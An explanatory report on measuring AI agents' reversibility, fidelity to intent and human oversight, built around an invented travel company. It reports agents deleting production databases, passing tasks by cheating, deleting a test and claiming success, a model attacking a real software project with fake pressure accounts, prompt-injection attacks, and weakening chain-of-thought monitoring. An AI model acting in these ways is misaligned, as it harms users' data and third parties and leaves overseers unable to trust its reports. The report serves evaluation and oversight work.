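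Their software gave the expected class in all 738 checks, which shows that it follows their rules. The checks don't show whether the rules are right, because the expected classes came from the same rules.

To examine the labels themselves, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and declined to rate two for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings, or 50.7%, matched the registry. Another 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale:

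| Registry label | Tools rated | Rating matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The labels at the two ends matched 85% of the time, and those in between only 21%. R1 and R2 tools are rare, but the sample deliberately included all of them. If each class were weighted by its size in the registry, about 74% of labels would match. That is still low for labels used to decide when an agent may act alone, and R1, the most permissive label for a write, matched least often.

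The review is weak evidence about who was right, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved an AI model's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some of those proposals were mistaken. In one, the model rated a browser search tool R0 because it overlooked an option that saves the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim independent agreement, and they attribute many differences to unstated assumptions about who may observe a change and who can reverse it. A company can avoid some of these differences by writing down its assumptions before labelling starts.

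### What happens when classes decide who gets asked

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how the classes would work as an approval rule. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and marked each call at which a given policy would have made the agent stop and ask. Of the runs, 1,112 came from τ²-Bench and 1,046 from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. There were 1,209 benign runs and 949 with a planted attack.

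Their main policy adds a session guard to the classes. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace it to a particular action in 29.

| When the software asks a person | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 benign runs |
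|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 extra catches come from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace and depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak. An agent can leak data this way by putting it in the address it requests. When the researchers counted page visits as ordinary reads, the catches fell back to 18. The gain therefore seems to come from tracking where data can go. Grading writes by how easily someone could undo them added no catches in this test.

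The classes also didn't save anyone work. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the guard would reduce the number of requests in benign runs, but it raised the number slightly, to about 1.57 per run. Saving a copy before eligible file edits removed only one benign request. The replay can't show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next. It covers one model, which is now well out of date, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the policy reduces harm in real use.

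### Searching for a way back

For each proposed call, POLAR reads the current state, searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the call, and scores each step. It blocks the call if the lowest score is below 0.80. People have to write rules beforehand about which tools undo which.

| Rule that applies to the step | Score |
|---|---|
| T1: another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| T2: it is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
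| T3: another tool compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − *l*) |
| T4: it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5: its effect reaches someone outside | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule writer's confidence and *l* is the size of the loss, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With *w* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.1, a compensable step scores 0.81 and passes. With *l* = 0.2 it scores 0.72, and the software blocks the call. An exact undo that the rule writer is only 72% sure of also scores 0.72, so an operator can't tell from the score alone whether the problem is the size of the loss or the rule writer's doubt.

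Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-Bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. For four of the six airline agents, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points. In retail, though, the score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's returns and exchanges 253 times because they affect someone outside and so score zero, even though many of the customers had presumably asked for them.

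Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every write when the researchers allowed only exact inverses. Yet one model's score rose by 0.087 under this restriction, compared with 0.080 with the full search. Weak agents may simply do better when they change less. Kang, Cho and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the software never carries out the undo sequences it finds. The sequences can help a person decide whether to approve a call, but they are untested.

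### Trying the undo

A recovery drill is a test in which someone makes a change, runs the undo and compares the result with the earlier state. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among agents with lasting memory, and undoing an external effect rarer still. It also points out that software can reverse a decision's effects only if it recorded them when the agent acted. The action record includes the earlier state for this reason.

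Waghmare and Sufi's drills show how an undo can fail even when it runs without an error. They edited four small text files, changed what happened next, and tried three ways of restoring each file. The outcome was the same for all four files:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing else changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | Restored | Restored | Restored |
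| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased her work | Stopped and kept her work | Removed the agent's edit and kept her work |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased her work | Stopped and kept her work | Stopped and kept her work |

When no backup was available, the software withheld the edit.

The registry labels a commit in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, as restorable. The documented undo worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo brought back the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress. When a colleague had made a later commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

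No single reversibility label for closing a browser tab is right in every case, because whether unsaved text could be recovered depended on how the page stored it and how the user tried to recover it. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three browsers.

The researchers chose these situations to challenge particular labels, used invented files, and had people edit one after another rather than at the same time. The results therefore give no estimate of how often an undo fails in practice.

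Whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is carried out. At Railway, a cloud hosting company, customers who deleted a storage volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how an AI agent found a customer's access token and deleted a production database through that interface. Railway recovered the data and has since given the interface the same 48-hour window. Before that change, a drill through the dashboard would have labelled the deletion as reversible for 48 hours, which was wrong for the interface the agent used.

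For the travel company, a drill could go like this:

1. Pick a common kind of write and make one in a test account, through the same interface and with the same credentials as the agent.
2. Have a colleague make a legitimate change afterwards.
3. Run the undo with only the employee's rights.
4. Check that the mistake is gone and the colleague's change is still there, and note the time and cost.
5. Repeat near the end of the undo period, and again whenever the service changes.

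A drill is a poor test of some writes. A test payment may not incur the fees of a real one, and a test email doesn't reach anyone who could act on it. The company has to classify these writes using the service's terms and past cases.

### A deleted course platform

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. By about 11 pm, the agent had deleted the live system of a different site, a course platform with two and a half years of students' homework and projects (Grigorev, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*; Fortune, 2026).

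Both sites used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The agent had advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began to build duplicates.

Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked the file, which put the live course platform back on the list of resources Terraform managed, and then proposed running "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

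Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Grigorev could not restore the database himself, which makes the deletion R3. It would have been R4 if Amazon had kept no copy. Before that night, he would have had good reason to call the database restorable, because Amazon backed it up every day. The command's name was not a reliable guide either, since "terraform destroy" would have deleted only the duplicates, as he wanted, if the state file had listed nothing else.

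Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups whose restoration he had never fully tested. He now runs a nightly recovery drill, in which software builds a new database from the latest backup, checks that the database is readable, and keeps it until the next night's copy is ready. This would catch a corrupt backup, but would not by itself have revealed February's problem, because those backups were fine until the deletion removed them. Finding that problem requires deleting a test database the way the agent might and then checking which backups remain. Grigorev has also added backups outside Terraform's control, switched on protection against deletion, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

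### One month of writes by class

The invented company sorts its 10,000 attempted writes into the four classes that apply to changes:

| Class | Writes | Share of attempted writes | Share of all 50,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 6,000 | 60% | 12% |
| Compensable | 3,000 | 30% | 6% |
| Recoverable only in part or at high cost | 600 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Irreversible | 400 | 4% | 0.8% |

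The 400 irreversible calls make up 4% of attempted writes but only 0.8% of all tool calls, because the other 40,000 calls are reads. Anthropic also used all tool calls as the denominator when it estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, so its figure isn't comparable with another operator's share of writes. If each of the 400 calls occurred in a different task, 8% of the company's 5,000 tasks would contain one.

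Zhai and colleagues use another denominator, the number of tools available for a task. Their "reversibility ratio" is the share of those tools that only read or that have an exact inverse. An operator can calculate it before the agent runs, but it gives a tool that the agent uses once a year the same weight as one it uses hourly. Zhai and colleagues infer from the ratio how many costly actions to expect in a run, which works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

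The count of 6,000 restorable writes is the most doubtful figure, because the R1 labels did so badly in Sufi's review. If just 2% of these writes turned out to be irreversible, the irreversible total would rise by 120, or 30%, to 520. The company should run its drills on this group first.

These shares are not error rates, since most of the 400 irreversible writes may be emails that employees wanted to send. The company learns more by looking up the class of each of the 60 unauthorised writes. At the overall rate, two or three of them would be irreversible, but unauthorised writes may well differ from the rest.

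The company can lower the irreversible share without improving the agent. Zhai and colleagues argue that no planning method can remove the consequences of an action already taken, so the solution is to change the tools or postpone the steps that nobody can reverse. For example, the travel agent could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or book refundable fares when they cost little more.

### Harm that an undo does not repair

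An action that can be undone can still do serious harm. If the agent locks an employee's online ticket on the morning of her flight and unlocks it that evening, the ticket is as it was before, but she has missed her meeting. Grigorev recovered his students' work, but their course platform was down for a day while some of them were finishing their final modules.

Waghmare and Sufi accept this, and say that reversibility should not replace judgements about severity or authorisation. The class only describes what someone can still do after a mistake. The company can use it to see where an early warning would help, since undoing a restorable write quickly can limit the damage, while an irreversible write has to be right before it runs.

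The company should also measure how long people take to notice a mistake. If an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours but employees usually spot a wrong booking after two days, they will usually be too late to cancel for free. The action record already has the time of each write, so the company only needs to add the time someone reported the problem and compare the time between the two with the time allowed for undoing the action.

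Irreversible actions can also be trivial, such as sending a thank-you note to a hotel. If the company asked a person about every write that wasn't restorable, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does by default, there would be 4,000 requests a month. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 33 hours, much of it spent on harmless messages and routine flight changes. The company therefore has to consider severity when deciding which of these writes need approval.

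Showing the classes to users could make them trust an agent too much. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave 37 people an interface that, among other features, marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Participants felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more than with an ordinary chat interface, although the researchers replayed the same outcomes in both. If a "reversible" label is wrong, that extra trust may lead people to approve changes they would otherwise have checked.

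## Measuring whether the agent did what the person meant

An agent can keep to its mandate, make only changes that someone can undo or compensate for, and still get the task wrong. Suppose the employee's meeting in Lisbon starts at 10:00 on Thursday, and the agent moves her outbound flight to one that lands at 9:20 that morning. She arrives late to the meeting, although the fare is under the cap, the travel policy allows the flight and the airline confirms the change. The authorisation check still labels the write "within the mandate", and the registry labels it compensable.

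### Three things called intent

"Intent" can refer to what the principal said, what the principal meant, or what the agent was aiming at. The employee said "rebook my trip, the meeting has moved". She meant that the agent should get her to Thursday's meeting in good time and home again afterwards. The agent's aim is harder to establish. It may have picked flights to suit the meeting, or picked the cheapest itinerary the policy allowed, which happened to suit the meeting. The bookings look the same either way, but an agent that aims for the cheapest itinerary will fail her when the cheapest flight lands too late for the meeting.

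A departure from intent is a task in which the agent's actions or result do not serve what the principal meant, whether or not the rules allowed them. Permission and purpose can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Serves what she meant | Departs from what she meant |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The agent books a flight for Wednesday evening, within the fare cap | The agent books the 9:20 arrival, within the fare cap |
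| Unauthorised | The agent buys the last seat that gets her there in time, for $230 more, without the approval that a rise above $200 requires | The agent cancels a colleague's hotel room to free one for her |

The employee may be grateful for the $230 seat, but it still belongs among the month's unauthorised writes. The 9:20 arrival involved no unauthorised write, so a company that measures only authorisation will never count it.

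The difference between what people say and what they mean can also change how an agent's behaviour looks. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess in a test of "your ability". The model ran Stockfish, a chess program, in all 20 attempts, won 19 games and drew one, and never disclosed the help. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably read "your ability" as including the tools available to it. Hoang then added a definition requiring the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. In five more attempts with this definition, the model did not use Stockfish and lost every game.

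Five runs is a small sample. If the model still used the engine 45% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of them. But a fall from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is far too large to be luck, so at least part of what looked like cheating came from the gap between what the prompt's author wrote and what the author wanted. That gap doesn't explain as easily why the model didn't mention the engine, although a model that thought the engine was allowed had no particular reason to mention it.

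Researchers use the word "intent" for both people and AI systems. Armesto and Kolb use it for the human purpose that they want to turn into rules. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses it for what an AI system is committed to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, write about a model's "intent to misbehave". A vendor's claim that its security product checks an agent's "intent" is therefore ambiguous. The product might compare the agent's actions with the user's request, or it might guess at the agent's aims from its reasoning, and the two results would not be comparable. Buyers have good reason to ask which sense the vendor means and what data the product reads. Intent can still be measured if each sense has its own definition and test.

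### What an agent was aiming at

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define intention without relying on access to anyone's thoughts. Ferreira traces one line of this work to Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is more than a desire because it constrains what a person considers afterwards. Someone who has decided to fly on Wednesday, for example, stops comparing Tuesday's fares. AI researchers built this idea into "belief-desire-intention" models, and Cohen and Levesque formally defined intention as choice with commitment. Ferreira reports no experiments, but points out that nobody observes agency directly, so anyone measuring it has to infer it from patterns of behaviour over time.

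*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that is closer to a test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

Suppose the travel agent's choices follow a simple score, with invented numbers: 10 points if the employee arrives in time, minus 3 for the trouble of changing a flight. Changing the flight scores 10 − 3 = 7 and leaving it alone scores 0, so the agent changes it. Now suppose she will arrive in time whatever the agent does. Changing the flight still scores 7, but leaving it alone scores 10, so the agent leaves it. Because guaranteeing her arrival changes the agent's choice, the agent intended her to arrive. Changing the flight also earns the airline a fee, but guaranteeing that fee would not alter the choice, so the fee is a side effect.

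This definition doesn't require an agent to have feelings or awareness. Its difficulty is practical, because an operator has no list of scores and can only change the facts and watch what the agent does. That is one of six instruments available to the company, and each has its own blind spot:

| Instrument | What it could reveal about the Lisbon trip | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and acceptance criteria confirmed beforehand | The agent has the wrong Thursday | Wishes that nobody thought to mention |
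| End-state check | The flight lands too late | How the agent got the result |
| Judge model reading the whole record | The agent's summary doesn't match its bookings | Anything outside the record |
| The principal's later corrections | She rebooked the flight herself | Faults she never noticed |
| The agent's written reasoning | A shortcut that the agent describes | A shortcut that it doesn't describe |
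| Rerun with one fact changed | The itinerary doesn't depend on the meeting time | Dependence on facts that nobody varied |

### Agreeing on the goal first

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the agent changes anything. The agent could reply, "You need to be in Lisbon by Wednesday night for a 10:00 meeting on Thursday 12 March, and home that evening. Is that right?" Her answer goes into the action record and gives the company a written standard for judging the result.

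The written standard in Armesto and Kolb's rebooking example covers the arrival deadline and the cabin, and it requires the agent to ask if the meeting time is missing. They warn that without explicit criteria, an agent may solve a plausible problem that nobody gave it. "Notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending one, logging the event or requesting approval. "Modernize this service" is ambiguous until someone specifies which behaviour must be preserved. They treat repeated clarification questions and shifting criteria as signs that a request is still ambiguous, and an operator can count both.

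Agents can also try to satisfy the written criteria instead of doing what the person meant. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When the researchers told agents that they would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent could have seen a teammate cheat. A company that tells its agent how it will check a booking should therefore keep a few checks private.

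Hoang's definition apparently solved the problem for one model in one game, but clearer instructions only reduced cheating in a larger study. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one.

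The two results are consistent if agents depart from a person's intent for more than one reason. Some departures are misunderstandings, which a better description of the task removes. Others persist even when the agent has been given the rule, and an operator can find those only by looking at what the agent did.

### Checking the end state

An end-state check compares the state of the services after the task with the acceptance criteria. For the Lisbon trip, the check could read the arrival time from the airline and the meeting's start time from the calendar, and pass only if the gap is at least three hours. It would catch the 9:20 arrival, uses almost no resources, and doesn't rely on the agent's account.

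The check would not catch an agent that left the flight alone and moved the calendar entry to Friday, because the gap between arrival and meeting would then be more than long enough. The company can prevent this by using the meeting time saved before the task began, but in general a check of the result can't distinguish doing the task from arranging for the check to pass.

Kouremetis found that, under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions, reading answer files left in the testing system and probing the details of the container they were running in.

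Kouremetis contrasts these figures with earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another. The audits used different denominators and probably different models, so closer reading is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cybersecurity tasks also give an agent unusual freedom to go looking for the answer. A travel-booking agent has fewer ways to cheat, so the company shouldn't assume that a third of its successful bookings are fake.

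*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead adds shortcuts to Terminal Bench, a set of coding and command-line tasks, and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on human readers or judge models to identify cheating, since both can be unreliable. The company could do something similar in a test account by leaving an expired approval code where the agent will find it. Software could then flag any booking that uses the code as a departure. The agent may still find a shortcut that the company didn't plant, which this check would miss.

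### Reading the whole record

A judge model reads the request, every tool call, the saved states and the agent's final message, and labels the task. The company would give it the definition of a departure from intent and ask for the evidence behind each label, such as the number of the call where the agent went wrong. Because the judge reads the agent's steps as well as the result, it can detect that the agent moved a meeting instead of a flight, or never opened the travel policy.

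Evaluators can also compare what the agent did with what it told the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them (roughly 170 sessions) and evaded monitoring about as often. In one session, a user asked an agent to update some tests. The agent couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test, which a check that ran only the remaining tests would have missed. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

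These sessions come from ordinary work, so the 2% rate is better evidence about daily use than a rate from a test designed to tempt the agent. But it covers only severe cases in one kind of job, and it comes from an organisation that makes software for analysing agents' records.

A judge can use only the record. If the employee told a colleague by phone that she wanted to avoid connections, the judge will accept a one-stop flight. The judge may also misinterpret the request in the same way as the agent, particularly if both run on the same model.

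The agent's reasoning can also mislead the judge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that convinces itself an action is acceptable can also mislead anyone reading its reasoning. They cite an earlier incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the same model's behaviour because faulty reasoning made it look justified. One precaution is to run the judge twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only its actions, and have a person review the tasks where the labels differ.

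### Waiting for the principal to object

The employee knows best what she meant, so if she changes the flight an hour later, asks for another hotel or complains, the company has evidence that no judge model can supply. The action record should link each correction to the original task so that the company can calculate the share of tasks that someone later had to correct.

It should also record why she made the change. If the organisers moved the meeting again, the company can't judge the first rebooking by the second. If she changed her mind about staying overnight, the agent did what she meant at the time.

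People can correct only what they notice, and some departures from what they meant are much easier to notice than others. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents, mostly from software developers' forums, and uses a model to sort them into overlapping categories. Of 3,607 reports, 43.4% concern overeagerness, in which an agent does more than the user wanted, and 17.2% concern destructive actions. Only 2.4% concern faked metrics, and 1.2% concern tampering with tests.

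The reports are unverified and come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. But the categories are in the order we would expect if people mostly report failures that are easy to see. A user sees at once that an agent has rewritten five files instead of one, but may not notice for months that it deleted a test if the remaining tests pass. Users' corrections are therefore good evidence that particular departures happened, but a poor way to estimate how many there were.

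### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile, and that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour even while it lasted. Monitoring could help in cases like Zhang's example, where the agent described deleting the test in its reasoning but left this out of its report.

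Training could remove evidence of shortcuts from a model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Anyone who measured shortcuts by reading the reasoning might then report a large improvement, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before.

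An operator that never trains a model can make a smaller version of the same mistake. If the travel company tries ten prompts and keeps the one that leads to the fewest warnings about the agent's reasoning, it may have chosen the prompt that makes the agent write least about its shortcuts, so the company should compare the prompts by what the agent did.

The outlook for this instrument is poor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. Both abilities make the written reasoning less informative. The first improves as models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. The second can grow with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both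 abilities imperfect proxies but expects that as models scale, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the institute's own tests of unreleased models.

For now, if an agent admits in its reasoning to removing a test, that is strong evidence that it knew what it was doing, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Järviniemi and colleagues, who could read the models' full reasoning, found that models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A search for such reasoning would have missed the attacks in the remaining runs.

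Asking the agent afterwards is no more reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Rerunning the task with one fact changed

The remaining instrument tests what the agent's choice depended on, as Ward and colleagues' definition requires. For the travel agent, the steps are:

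1. Copy the action record up to the decision in question, such as the choice of flight before call 8.
2. Change one fact. For example, move the meeting from Thursday to Friday.
3. Let the agent continue several times, with simulated tools that return realistic answers and book nothing.
4. Do the same without the change, because a model's choices vary from run to run.
5. Compare the two sets of bookings.

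If the agent still books a Wednesday flight after the company changes the meeting date to Friday, the date did not determine its choice, even if its reasoning mentioned it. The company can also change a fact that should make no difference, such as the order of the airline's flight list. If the booking changes with the order, the agent was probably taking the first acceptable option.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* used this design to study agents that can see one another's work. In some experiments, the researchers showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most still did when it was labelled "rejected", so seeing the cheat mattered a great deal whatever its label. An operator whose agents share notes should expect departures from intent to come in clusters, and should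 find out where the first one came from.

UK AISI applied this method to its own July 2026 incident by replaying it. The exercise had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

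The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One innocent explanation is that it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing the summary of earlier work that the model relied on in long tasks. At the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, they inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

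| Change to the summary | When asked | When left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| About four additions, on average | More often than not, called the attack harmful and out of scope | Kept attacking |
| All 16 additions | Called it harmful and out of scope more often still | Attacked in every observed run |
| All 16, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Not reported | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

The added facts changed the model's answers but not its attack rate. By Ward and colleagues' standard, whether the maintainer was real therefore had little to do with the attack. An explicit prohibition had a large effect, but three attacks in 25 runs is still a lot after such a clear instruction.

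Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have that file too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. They also say the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of the training.

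Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

These replays should be interpreted with caution. The new facts appeared in a summary, whereas an operator would normally put such limits in its instructions. The tools were simulated, and a model that suspects this may behave differently. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the seven models without the gap, may have held back partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. We can't infer from the replays how often an agent that books hotels would behave this way.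 But they do undermine the common practice of seeking reassurance by asking a model whether it would do something harmful and treating the answer as a forecast.

### How often agents cheat in Gray Swan's tests

In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets the goal by a route that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

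| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the highest and lowest scores are real, but the order of models with similar scores may not be. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is wide compared with the gaps near the top of the table. An average over scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model scores 4% if it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheats in 4% of the runs of every scenario. An operator might be able to prevent the first pattern, but the second is unpredictable. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can check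 which pattern a model follows.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The definition combines things that the travel company measures separately. Deleting another team's file to free up space departs from intent, though it may be authorised if the agent had permission to clear the store. Overstepping a limit is closer to an out-of-mandate action. A model's score therefore can't replace either of the company's own rates. It is more useful for choosing between models before deployment, since a company choosing between models that score 1% and 60% hardly needs a narrower interval.

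### What the judge flags in one month

The invented company has a judge model read the action records of all 5,000 tasks. It flags 400 of them, or 8%, as departures from intent. (The company also made 400 irreversible writes that month, but the two counts have nothing to do with each other.)

Most of these flags concern behaviour the authorisation check couldn't have found. The 60 unauthorised writes fall in at most 60 tasks, so at least 340 of the flagged tasks contain none. Some of those tasks may involve late arrivals, hotels on the wrong side of the city or summaries that leave out a step, and others may be good trips that the judge misunderstood.

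The company should store the judge's version and instructions with each month's figure, because a new version could change the 8% figure even if the agent behaved the same. It should also keep the evidence for each flag, so that a reader can find the call that prompted it. The judge will have flagged some tasks wrongly and missed some real departures, so the true number of departures could be well above or below 400. To estimate it, people need to check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged tasks.

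## Measuring human oversight

The company's count of 60 unauthorised writes is only as reliable as the approvals it is based on, so the company has to measure its reviewers as well as its agent.

In the invented month, people receive 1,200 approval requests from the agent and the checks around it. They approve 1,110 and refuse 90, taking 20 seconds on average. The company also logs how often people interrupt the agent and how often it asks them a question. None of these counts is enough by itself:

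| What the company sees | If oversight is working | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Many approval requests | The agent asks about writes that matter | It asks about everything, so people stop reading |
| Many approvals | Most requests are fine | People approve by habit |
| Few refusals | The agent rarely proposes a bad write | Reviewers miss the bad ones |
| Fast decisions | The requests are clear | Nobody reads them |
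| Few interruptions | The runs are going well | Nobody is watching |
| Many questions from the agent | The requests were ambiguous | It asks for facts it could look up |

Some combinations of measures are more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers take longer over complicated actions than simple ones, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. A manager who spends 20 seconds each on a calendar note and a €3,000 group booking probably isn't reading the booking.

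Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law. A manager who knows that fast decisions look bad can leave a request open without spending the extra time reviewing it.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports figures of this kind from real use. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers build their own agents, and on sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but had to examine each tool call from the API separately.

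Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, using separate Claude Code data, also found that sessions were very short on average, while the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

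Anthropic acknowledges that run length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. But run length rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

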